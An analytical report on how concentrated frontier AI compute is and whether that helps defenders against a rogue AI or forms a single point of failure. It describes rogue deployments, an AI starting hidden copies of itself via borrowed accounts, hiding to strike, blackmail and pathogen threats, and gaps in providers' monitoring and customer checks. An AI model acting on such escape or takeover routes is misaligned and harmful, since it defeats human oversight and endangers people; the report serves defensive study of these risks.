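# Concentration of frontier AI compute in a few companies: an advantage for defenders or a single point of failure?

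## What is frontier compute, and what does it mean to control it?

Frontier compute is the world's stock of the kind of data-centre chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the five "hyperscalers" (named for the size of their data centres), own about 70% of the world's AI computing power. The companies that train the leading models, known as frontier developers, often own very little. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, from hyperscalers and from CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a newer kind of company whose main business is renting out AI chips).

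An AI system that turned against the people in charge of it would need chips to run on, and so would any AI systems those people used to stop it. Concentrated ownership of chips therefore affects both sides. To judge its effect, we need to know what a chip count measures and what it means to control a chip.

### Accelerators, fleets and the H100-equivalent

An accelerator is a chip built for AI workloads, which consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic done in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, that an accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and that a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025.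 An organisation's fleet is all the accelerators it owns or operates, usually spread over many sites. A compute holder is an organisation with a large fleet.

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of a fleet's computing power. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates most discussion of the subject relies on, converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The number of bits refers to the precision of the numbers in the arithmetic. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and 8 bits is precise enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a fleet of 100,000 H100s and 100,000 TPUv7s comes to about 330,000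 H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses their 16-bit speed.

The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that a chip can run well below its advertised speed because of a bottleneck elsewhere, such as the rate at which data moves in and out of memory. The arrangement of chips also affects how much of their peak speed is used. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an Nvidia design that sends the memory-heavy phase of running a model to one group of chips and the arithmetic-heavy phase to another, which keeps more of the hardware busy without changing its peak speed.

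For this report, the biggest gap concerns inference (running a model after training), because a fleet's usefulness in an emergency would depend a good deal on how many AI agents it could run. In the Epoch report *Inference Performance Index*, Li (2026) set out to measure inference capacity directly, taking into account memory and the links between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index puts Nvidia's newer GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 on agent workloads, compared with only 2.5 times on 8-bit speed. Part of the difference comes from how the chips are linked. In groups of 72, the GB300 has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity per chip of a sister product that uses the same silicon in groups of eight.

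Suppose one side has 750,000 H100s and the other has 100,000 GB300s. The second side has 25% of the total in H100e (250,000 out of a million), but about 77% of the capacity to run agents, because on that measure each GB300 is equivalent to 25 H100s. Real fleets are more mixed, and the factor of 25 applies to the particular workloads in Li's model. Still, shares of world compute measure peak arithmetic, and whoever has the newest chips can probably run more agents than their share suggests. The two measures are also diverging. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) estimates that worldwide capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

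Another problem is that Epoch mostly counts chips when the vendor books the sale, which can be weeks or months before they are installed and running. Its count can therefore include chips that neither attackers nor defenders can use yet.

### Four kinds of control

When people say that a company "has" a certain amount of compute, they may mean any of four things. The company may own the chips. It may operate the data centre, running the power, cooling, network and machines. It may rent capacity and decide what runs there. Or it may supply the model that runs on the machines, whoever pays for them.

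Published figures usually count chips by owner. When a developer uses a cloud company's chips, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. It defines ownership loosely, since a joint venture or outside investors may hold part of the title and a lender may have a claim on the chips as collateral. Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Developers may use chips they don't own, and much of Google's fleet is unavailable to its own AI lab, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for search and advertising. Location is also a poor guide, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, because customers can use many of the largest machines remotely through the cloud.

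Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, can serve as an example for all four. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built it, and SpaceX later acquired xAI. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX had trouble linking the site to its other data centres, with delays on the connections and mismatched chips, and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The two companies have since expanded the deal, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) puts its possible total at $120.5 billion. Suppose a job on Colossus 1 starts to behave alarmingly and someone wants to stop it.

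SpaceX, as owner, can decide who gets the chips next, but it has almost no control over who uses them now. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one of their two agreements, or March 2027 on the other, and that the lease continues for 90 days after notice. An outside investor or a lender would have even less immediate control.

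SpaceX also operates the machines, so its staff can immediately cut power to a row of them or disconnect them from the network, whatever the software on them is doing. This stops every job on those machines, and an operator that sees only electricity use and network traffic may not know which machines to choose, or even that anything is wrong. The staff could physically take this step even if the lease did not permit it.

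Anthropic, as the renter, has the most precise control. Its engineers choose which jobs run, so they can stop one without affecting the others and withdraw the credentials it relies on. They are also the people most likely to notice a problem, since they know what the job was meant to do. But this control depends on Anthropic's own accounts and tools, and it may fail if the problem started there.

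Anthropic also supplies the model, so it can take it out of service or replace it with another version. At Colossus 1, this adds little to the control Anthropic already has as the renter. It matters more when the supplier is not also the renter. The big clouds all host services that offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to other customers, along with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Once a copy of an open-weight model is on someone else's machine, its supplier cannot stop it.

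Two companies fill all four roles at Colossus 1. Other chains involve more companies. Microsoft, for instance, acquires some capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. One of those customers could be running a model from a fourth company, on chips that Microsoft neither owns nor houses. The neocloud, Microsoft, the customer and the model's developer could each reasonably claim to control such a machine, but only some of them could stop a job on it within hours.

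### Control planes, tenants and blast radius

People almost always stop a job on a large cloud by sending a request to the control plane, the software and identity systems through which the provider creates, configures and stops machines. *Control planes and data planes*, a technical guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes what happens when a customer asks for a new virtual server. The control plane finds a physical machine with room, assigns it a network connection, prepares storage, issues the credentials the server will use and applies the rules about what may connect to it. The server then does its work in the data plane, which is designed to be simpler than the control plane and so fails less often.

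BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* explains that a running server can keep going while the control plane, the system for describing or replacing it, is down. This helps keep a shop's website online, but it also means that a control plane failure leaves a dangerous job running and removes the usual means of ending it. Stopping the job then falls to people with access to the power and the network.

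Cloud customers are tenants whose workloads run on shared infrastructure. The provider's software keeps each tenant out of the others' data and machines, but they all depend on the same underlying systems, and the provider has administrative access across them. Leasing an entire site, as Anthropic did, removes most of the other tenants, but the customer still depends on the provider, which keeps its administrative access.

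The blast radius of a failure or compromise is how much of a system it can reach. An attacker with one customer's password can reach that customer's machines, while an attacker with the provider's administrative access might reach those of many customers, depending on how the provider has divided its systems. Designers reduce the blast radius by splitting a system into compartments so that a fault in one does not spread. AWS's *Fault tolerance and fault isolation* describes such compartments as "fault containers".

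How large to make the compartments is a design choice. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) describes how Amazon's designers, planning the company's second region in Ireland, considered joining it to the first in a seamless network (a region is a group of data centres in one part of the world). The storage service would have behaved as one global store, and anyone with access could have changed the same data from either side of the Atlantic. That would have been convenient, but a bad change on one side could have damaged the data on the other. Amazon isolated its regions instead, though not completely. BTW Media notes that the control planes for several company-wide services, including the one that manages access permissions, sit in a single region, often the one in the eastern United States.

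### Rogue AI and the legitimate share

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends against the will of those entitled to control it. This definition concerns conduct, so it does not require malice or consciousness. It excludes ordinary malfunctions, such as wrong answers or server crashes, and human misuse, such as a criminal getting help from an obedient model. The narrower term "rogue deployment" means AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might use a borrowed account to start extra copies of itself on idle accelerators.

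The legitimate share is the fraction of world compute controlled by actors who would oppose a rogue AI. A compute holder might not oppose the system because it had not noticed it, did not believe the warnings or saw some advantage in waiting. It might also oppose the system but be unable to act. If a rogue deployment were running on Colossus 1 and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could end it, SpaceX would still own every chip, but the legitimate share would have fallen. That share can change within hours, while ownership changes over years, so the four kinds of control have to be kept separate. A company that owns chips is a possible defender, but it can use them for defense only if it can stop and redirect the jobs running on them.

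### The two readings

On one reading, concentration helps defenders. A few companies hold most of the world's compute, and they have strong reasons to oppose a rogue AI. A rogue system would have only the compute it could steal, rent or buy. Its opponents would start with far more chips, and they are few enough that each would know whom to contact.

Concentration can also be read as a single point of failure, because one event could take a large part of the world's compute out of its owner's control. An outsider, human or AI, could breach a provider and take over its control plane. An insider could misuse access granted by the company. Or a developer could deploy a misaligned model, one with aims its makers did not intend, across a large fleet. That would require no break-in, because the model would already be running on the chips.

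## Who holds the world's AI compute, and is it becoming more concentrated?

Ownership of AI compute became more concentrated during 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world total rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. In 2026 ownership may have begun to spread a little, because SpaceX, CoreWeave and Anthropic, which are not among the five, have been adding chips quickly. But use seems to be getting more concentrated, with OpenAI and Anthropic taking a growing share of the world's compute, whoever owns it.

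### Counting the owners

Companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they buy, so Epoch AI estimates their purchases from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute and reports its revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by average chip prices gives the total number of chips sold, but dividing the total among buyers is harder. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each of them buys. Epoch AI estimates that, for most of 2025, Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%.

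Epoch AI checks the analysts' estimates against companies' capital spending. The analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same through 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen even as Meta spent heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the figure. It also adjusts for discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, hyperscalers get 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

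Epoch AI assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, because it found no sign that outside buyers had received any by the end of 2025. AMD's chips are harder to assign, because the split relies on Omdia's figures for 2024, extended to 2025 with wide error bars. Epoch AI then runs a model that draws each uncertain input from its range many times, and reports the median result as its headline figure.

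The table below shows who held the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when the total was about 20 million H100e. The row for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the 71% minus Google's and Meta's shares.

| Holder | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | about 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 million | about 35% |
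| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | about 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | about 550,000 | about 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3 million | about 17% |

Google leads because of its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans about 7% of world compute, nearly as much as the rise from 63% to 71%. The rise is still probably real, because many of the possible errors would push the early and late figures in the same direction.

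Epoch AI has also published lower figures. The five companies hold around 60% of Nvidia chips, but their share of all AI compute rises to about 71% when TPUs and Trainium are included, because those chips belong entirely to two of the five. An Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share of world compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. These figures are a few points below the 71% and 63%, but they show a similar rise. The difference probably reflects rounding or a different version of the data, so the lower figure is not evidence that the share has fallen.

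All these numbers are about a year old. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its trend because the data were not final. World capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so the chips in the table probably make up less than half of what exists today, and purchases in 2026 could have changed the shares a lot. At that growth rate, the five companies' share would fall below 60% by the end of 2026 only if they bought less than about 53% of the computing power sold that year.

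That seems unlikely. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, found that capital spending by the five and SpaceX had tripled since the start of 2025, to an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. However, Nvidia's growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026 came mainly from smaller customers, and the five slipped to a little over half of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's figures leave out the custom chips that Google and Amazon also add. The 71% may be near the peak, but a small decline is much more plausible than a collapse.

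### Counting the users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
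| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's running compute depends on how long buyers take to install chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' combined share is 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. In May 2026, before these medians came out, Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half, which holds unless installation is slow. It put OpenAI alone at 10–15%.

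Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that into 1.74 million H100e using Nvidia's sales mix and each chip's power draw. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That estimate deserves some suspicion because it comes from a competitor, but other evidence supports it. A single Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have wide intervals because they depend on how the parent companies divide their chips internally.

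A developer's total compute also depends on which machines are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI does not direct. Epoch AI leaves these machines out, and including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Leaving them out makes sense here because the question is who controls the machines.

The compute that the leading developers do not use serves many other purposes. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, use much of Meta's compute and some of Google's. Smaller developers train and run their own models, and many companies run open-weight models.

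### From 20% to 80%

Epoch AI's May analysis includes what it calls a naive illustration of how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb this remaining compute. Suppose the two together have 20% of the world total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after *t* years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

That gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Epoch AI rounds the last figure to about 80%. The formula passes 100% soon afterwards, so it cannot hold indefinitely.

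The starting share of 20% is the top of Epoch AI's range of 15% to 20% for the two companies. Starting from 15% gives 63% after five years. The fourfold growth was OpenAI's growth rate in 2024 and 2025, and the illustration applies it to Anthropic as well. The threefold growth of the world total comes from 2025 alone, which Epoch AI warns is too little evidence for a stable trend.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world total also grows 2.5-fold a year and the two developers still quadruple their compute annually, their share rises from 20% to more than 80% in only three years. If they triple it each year, their share reaches about 50% after five years. If their compute grows no faster than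 the world total, their share stays at 20%.

Spending in 2026 suggests that the gap is still wide, at least for Anthropic. Epoch AI cites reports that the company planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, nearly as much as the $6.8 billion it spent in all of 2025. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers the commitments behind that growth. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple the year before. Since chips are getting cheaper for the same performance, its compute could more than triple.

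The later years of the illustration are much harder to believe. Once the two developers had taken most of the spare capacity, they could keep quadrupling only if the world built chips that fast. By Epoch AI's calculation, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. An 80% share would also leave a fifth of the world's compute for everyone else, including Google and Meta, which have their own AI labs and advertising businesses. A rise in the two developers' share to between a third and a half over the next few years seems plausible. The 80% figure shows where unequal growth rates lead, but I would put little weight on it as a forecast.

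### Where the new capacity is going

No single site holds much of the world's AI compute. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100e in Epoch AI's late November 2026 data. That is around 3% of the world total if global compute has kept growing at its recent pace. Ownership and use of the sites are more concentrated, though the biggest additions of 2026 differ a good deal in who owns and uses them.

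| Capacity | Operating | Planned | Owner of the chips | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | about 280,000 H100e | complete | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 1.48 million H100e | about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027 | SpaceX, with outside investors | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, probably Google |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.02 million H100e | 450,000 GPUs, or about 1.1 million H100e | Oracle | OpenAI |
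| CoreWeave, all sites | 850 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2025 | about 1.7 GW by the end of 2026 | CoreWeave | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta |
| Anthropic's TPU order | first deliveries probably in early 2026 | 1 GW, or about 600,000 chips, in 2026 | Anthropic or its financiers | Anthropic |

SpaceX is the clearest case of a new large owner. Its Colossus 1 and 2 sites together now hold about 1.75 million H100e, roughly three times as much as at the end of 2025. SpaceX operates both sites but now largely rents out their compute to other companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting out compute. Even Google, the largest owner, has agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026.

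That price allows a rough estimate of how much of its compute SpaceX has committed to customers. Google's 110,000 GPUs equal about 280,000 H100e. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. At Google's price per H100e, that would buy around 940,000 H100e, giving the two customers about 70% of SpaceX's present fleet. The true share could be quite different, because Anthropic may pay a different price and SpaceX is still adding chips. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the largest new fleet outside the five hyperscalers is going to one frontier developer and one hyperscaler.

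Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX may grow further. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) quotes Elon Musk saying that Anthropic could seek another 10 GW. For comparison, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database total 15.7 GW. Because Musk is the seller, his remark is weak evidence that Anthropic will sign for that capacity, and even weaker evidence that anyone will build it.

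Neoclouds follow a similar pattern. CoreWeave is by far the largest, and it has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. Nvidia supports neoclouds to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market, which is one reason to expect ownership to spread. But in the first quarter of 2026, two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of CoreWeave's capacity therefore goes to companies that already had a great deal of compute.

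Stargate Abilene, the world's second-largest site by computing capacity, divides the roles further. Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site. OpenAI uses it and, as far as Epoch AI knows, owns no part of it.

Developers have also begun to buy their own chips. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them. The roughly 600,000 chips due in 2026 equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects them to be 10–20% of the year's TPU production. Forkast, however, describes a financing in which a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single deal, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Investors would then own the chips, while Anthropic would decide what to run on them.

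Anthropic is building its own infrastructure partly to reduce its dependence on cloud providers, according to its stock-market filing, which Klein quotes. The company leases the buildings, hires specialist operators to manage them, and buys some of the equipment itself. This would probably give Anthropic more direct control than it has as a cloud tenant. It would also remove a second organisation with administrative access that might be able to stop a job if Anthropic's own tools failed.

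OpenAI's plans are larger but further from completion. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 GW in contracts between OpenAI and chip companies, compared with the 1.9 GW OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Of the contracted capacity, 10 GW depends on a custom Broadcom chip that had not shipped in volume by July 2026.

Governments outside the United States are supporting projects to build national capability, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. They look like the best hope of spreading control more widely, but Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of them. Many of the owners are neoclouds, which can rent to foreign customers like any other cloud. Nscale, for example, has committed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Microsoft.

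The largest state-backed plan in Air Street Press' index is in the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia's Humain has announced up to 600,000 GB300s. That is about 1.5 million H100e, roughly what Colossus 2 already has. South Korea's national programme is for 260,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 650,000 H100e. Both figures are planned totals, and in July 2026 the index listed both projects among those still on paper or being installed. They may be somewhat further along than that, because the index can be out of date. It still listed about 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 as "installing", although Epoch AI estimates that a first batch of that size was running by October 2025.

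Europe has more machines in operation, though on a much smaller scale. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 23,536 Nvidia GPUs, and the French developer Mistral runs 13,800 at a site called Bruno. Colossus 2 has roughly 60 times JUPITER's capacity in H100e. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, puts Europe's present share of world compute at 5%. In its optimistic version, the share reaches 15% by 2031, with most of the extra capacity arriving in the last two years because large data centres take a long time to build.

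So far, new sites have spread the location of compute much more than control over it. A government that attracts a large data centre gains physical access to it. But to use the machines for its own defense, it would also need authority over whoever runs the software, often a company in another country.

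## Why might concentration help the defenders?

People who see concentrated compute as an asset usually make one of two arguments. The majority argument is that defenders with most of the world's compute can run far more AI systems than a rogue AI can, and so should win a contest with it. The denial argument is that a few large providers can stop a rogue AI from getting much compute. The two are easy to confuse, but they depend on different assumptions.

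### The majority argument

The best-known form of this argument is the strategy-stealing assumption, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is useful for many different goals. Humans need it because they are still working out what they want, while the AI may have a single fixed goal.

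The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, which does no harm, and then follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The first player uses the strategy without copying the opponent's moves. Likewise, Christiano expects an aligned AI to find plans that work as well as an unaligned AI's by searching in the same way.

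Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans can split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and every coalition can use its own version of the AI's strategy. All 100 players then have equal resources and equally good plans, so each can expect 1/100 of the eventual influence, and the humans together can expect 99%. By the same reasoning, a side that starts with any share of the resources can expect to end with the same share of the influence. The humans could do better by cooperating to shut the unaligned AI down.

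"Resources" here include money, land and political authority as well as chips. Compute matters because it limits how many AI workers each side can run. The five hyperscalers' 71% share would be a large majority on its own if they could direct all of it.

Defenders may find it harder to combine small fleets of chips than to split up a large one. If their 99% of compute is spread across thousands of small fleets, none of them alone can copy a plan that needs 1% in one place, such as training a new frontier model. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer had about 0.1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Its operators could match a rogue AI with a fleet of the same size, but they would need partners against one with ten times as much. Google, with about 25%, could field 25 fleets of 1% each without partners. Large holders therefore have some advantage even under the majority argument, though smaller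 ones could get the same result by pooling their chips.

### Where a majority fails

Christiano's essay is mostly about ways the assumption could be false, and he considers misalignment the most important. If the AI systems on the defenders' chips do not work for the defenders, much of the 99% is not really theirs. The argument therefore applies to a world in which developers have mostly solved alignment and a few systems go wrong by accident or by design. If developers deploy unaligned systems everywhere, those systems could end up with most of the resources, and they would then have the advantage.

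The two sides may also know very different things. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI with 1% of the resources would probably hide from its much stronger opponents and prepare a single strike that they could not block. Humans could likewise destroy the AI with overwhelming force, but only if they knew that it existed and where it was.

Even with both sides in the open, destruction may be cheaper than protection. An AI could threaten to kill people with a pathogen, for example, and people could not make an equivalent threat against software that doesn't get sick. Suppose an attack has a probability *p* of wiping out the defenders, and the contest is otherwise proportional. Their expected share is then

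99% × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is, for illustration, 20%, defenders who start with a 99% share can expect 79%. Raising their starting share to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, while halving *p* would add about ten. Beyond a certain point, defenders would gain more from vaccines and secure software than from more chips.

Some plans are also hard for defenders to copy. A rogue AI can break into servers, steal money and blackmail officials, while companies and governments have to obey the law. Defenders also want to understand and approve what their own AI systems do. Christiano argued that an aligned AI could still pursue the resources its users think are valuable. That seems right for chips and money, which everyone knows are useful, but less convincing for a plan whose value only the AI can see. Another commenter answered him by comparing the defenders' position to playing chess against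 a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is gaining better positions, but you can't do much about it unless you let a program of your own choose every move.

Holding most of the compute may give defenders some deterrent effect, even without a contest. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, analyses an AI's decision to go rogue much like an employee's decision to steal $10 million. The employee would weigh the money against her chance of getting caught, her dislike of lying and stealing, and how content she is with her job. When legitimate actors hold a large share of compute, an attempt to go rogue is more likely to fail, so an AI that cares about failure has more reason to cooperate. The deterrent would be weaker for an AI whose developer plans to replace it within months, because it has less to lose.

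### The denial argument

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the basis of the denial argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though they were mainly interested in how governments could regulate AI developers. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Frontier projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies design, manufacture and rent them out.

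For a rogue AI, the property of compute that matters most is what Sastry and colleagues call excludability. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network or the power. A chip busy with one job also can't do another. A thief can copy a stolen model endlessly, and the owner can't take the copies back, but stolen computing time ends when the owner reclaims the machine. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner can easily expel hackers after detecting them, perhaps from unusual energy or compute use.

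The same paper warns that a single copy of a model is extremely difficult to find because it can run on relatively little compute. Denying a rogue AI compute can therefore limit how large it grows, but probably can't eliminate every copy.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for cloud providers in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed that providers protect AI systems from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check customers' claims and cut off those who break the rules. Banks do similar work against money laundering, and far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can open a bank account. The table gives their assessment of what providers could do in 2024.

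| Task | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Verify the identity of a large customer | Likely feasible with a rigorous process |
| Tell large-scale training from large-scale inference | Likely feasible |
| Estimate how much compute a large job has used | Feasible |
| Cut off an account | Highly feasible, and already common |
| Cut off a particular model | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data |
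| Keep out well-resourced expert attackers | Ordinary measures are probably insufficient |

If a rogue AI rents chips under a false name, the provider can close the account without harming anyone else. If the AI instead runs inside a legitimate customer's fleet, the provider may see only a large inference job, with no way to separate the rogue copies from the customer's other work. Closing the whole account would also remove a defender's compute.

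### Do providers know who their customers are?

A provider can refuse a dangerous customer only if it recognises one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a general rule that would require American cloud infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024), a check that banks call "know your customer". The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the later one in January 2025.

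Since then the US government has imposed many such checks through individual chip licences and agreements with other countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). For example, under a rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026), one condition for exporting certain chips to China is that the recipient screen its own customers, so that unauthorised users can't access the chips remotely. Sellers also have to check more than a customer's address. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises them to investigate who owns and controls the company.

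A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said the rule was meant to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

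Data centres that rent out chips on a large scale now have a strong reason to find out who their biggest customers are. But the new rule sorts customers by nationality, so it would not cover a rogue AI that rented chips through an American front company or used an American firm's existing account.

Enforcement is also difficult. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate enhanced customer checks as moderately effective, but point out that these screen buyers before a sale and can't monitor them afterwards. They expect BIS to remain short of resources even if it receives the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027.

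Inspectors can be fooled too. In a 2026 case involving three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors alleged a scheme to replace servers already smuggled to China with non-working replicas bearing labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that AI-generated video could deceive a remote inspector, and a rogue AI would be well placed to produce it.

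The providers' own systems mostly identify accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined how the large platforms handle customers of hosted models. Amazon's service ties requests to a customer identity and offers audit logs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though customers can opt for no retention. Google has a 90-day standard tier of abuse monitoring and a 60-day tier for designated models, including Claude Mythos, in settings where they could be misused. These records would help investigators trace a known incident, but they are much less useful against someone who has stolen a customer's password, because the requests would appear to come from that customer.

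Stricter checks have drawbacks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that such checks conflict with privacy law, and it doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. It also questions whether a dangerous inference job would use enough compute to stand out. This second doubt is stronger now that ordinary customers run large teams of agents.

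A customer turned away by one provider can also spread the same job across several others, or across several countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The paper describes a proposal in which each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without needing to see the customer's code or data. But each provider would see only its own part of the job, so catching a customer who splits work carefully would require warnings based on combined records.

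### Whose side are the defenders' AIs on?

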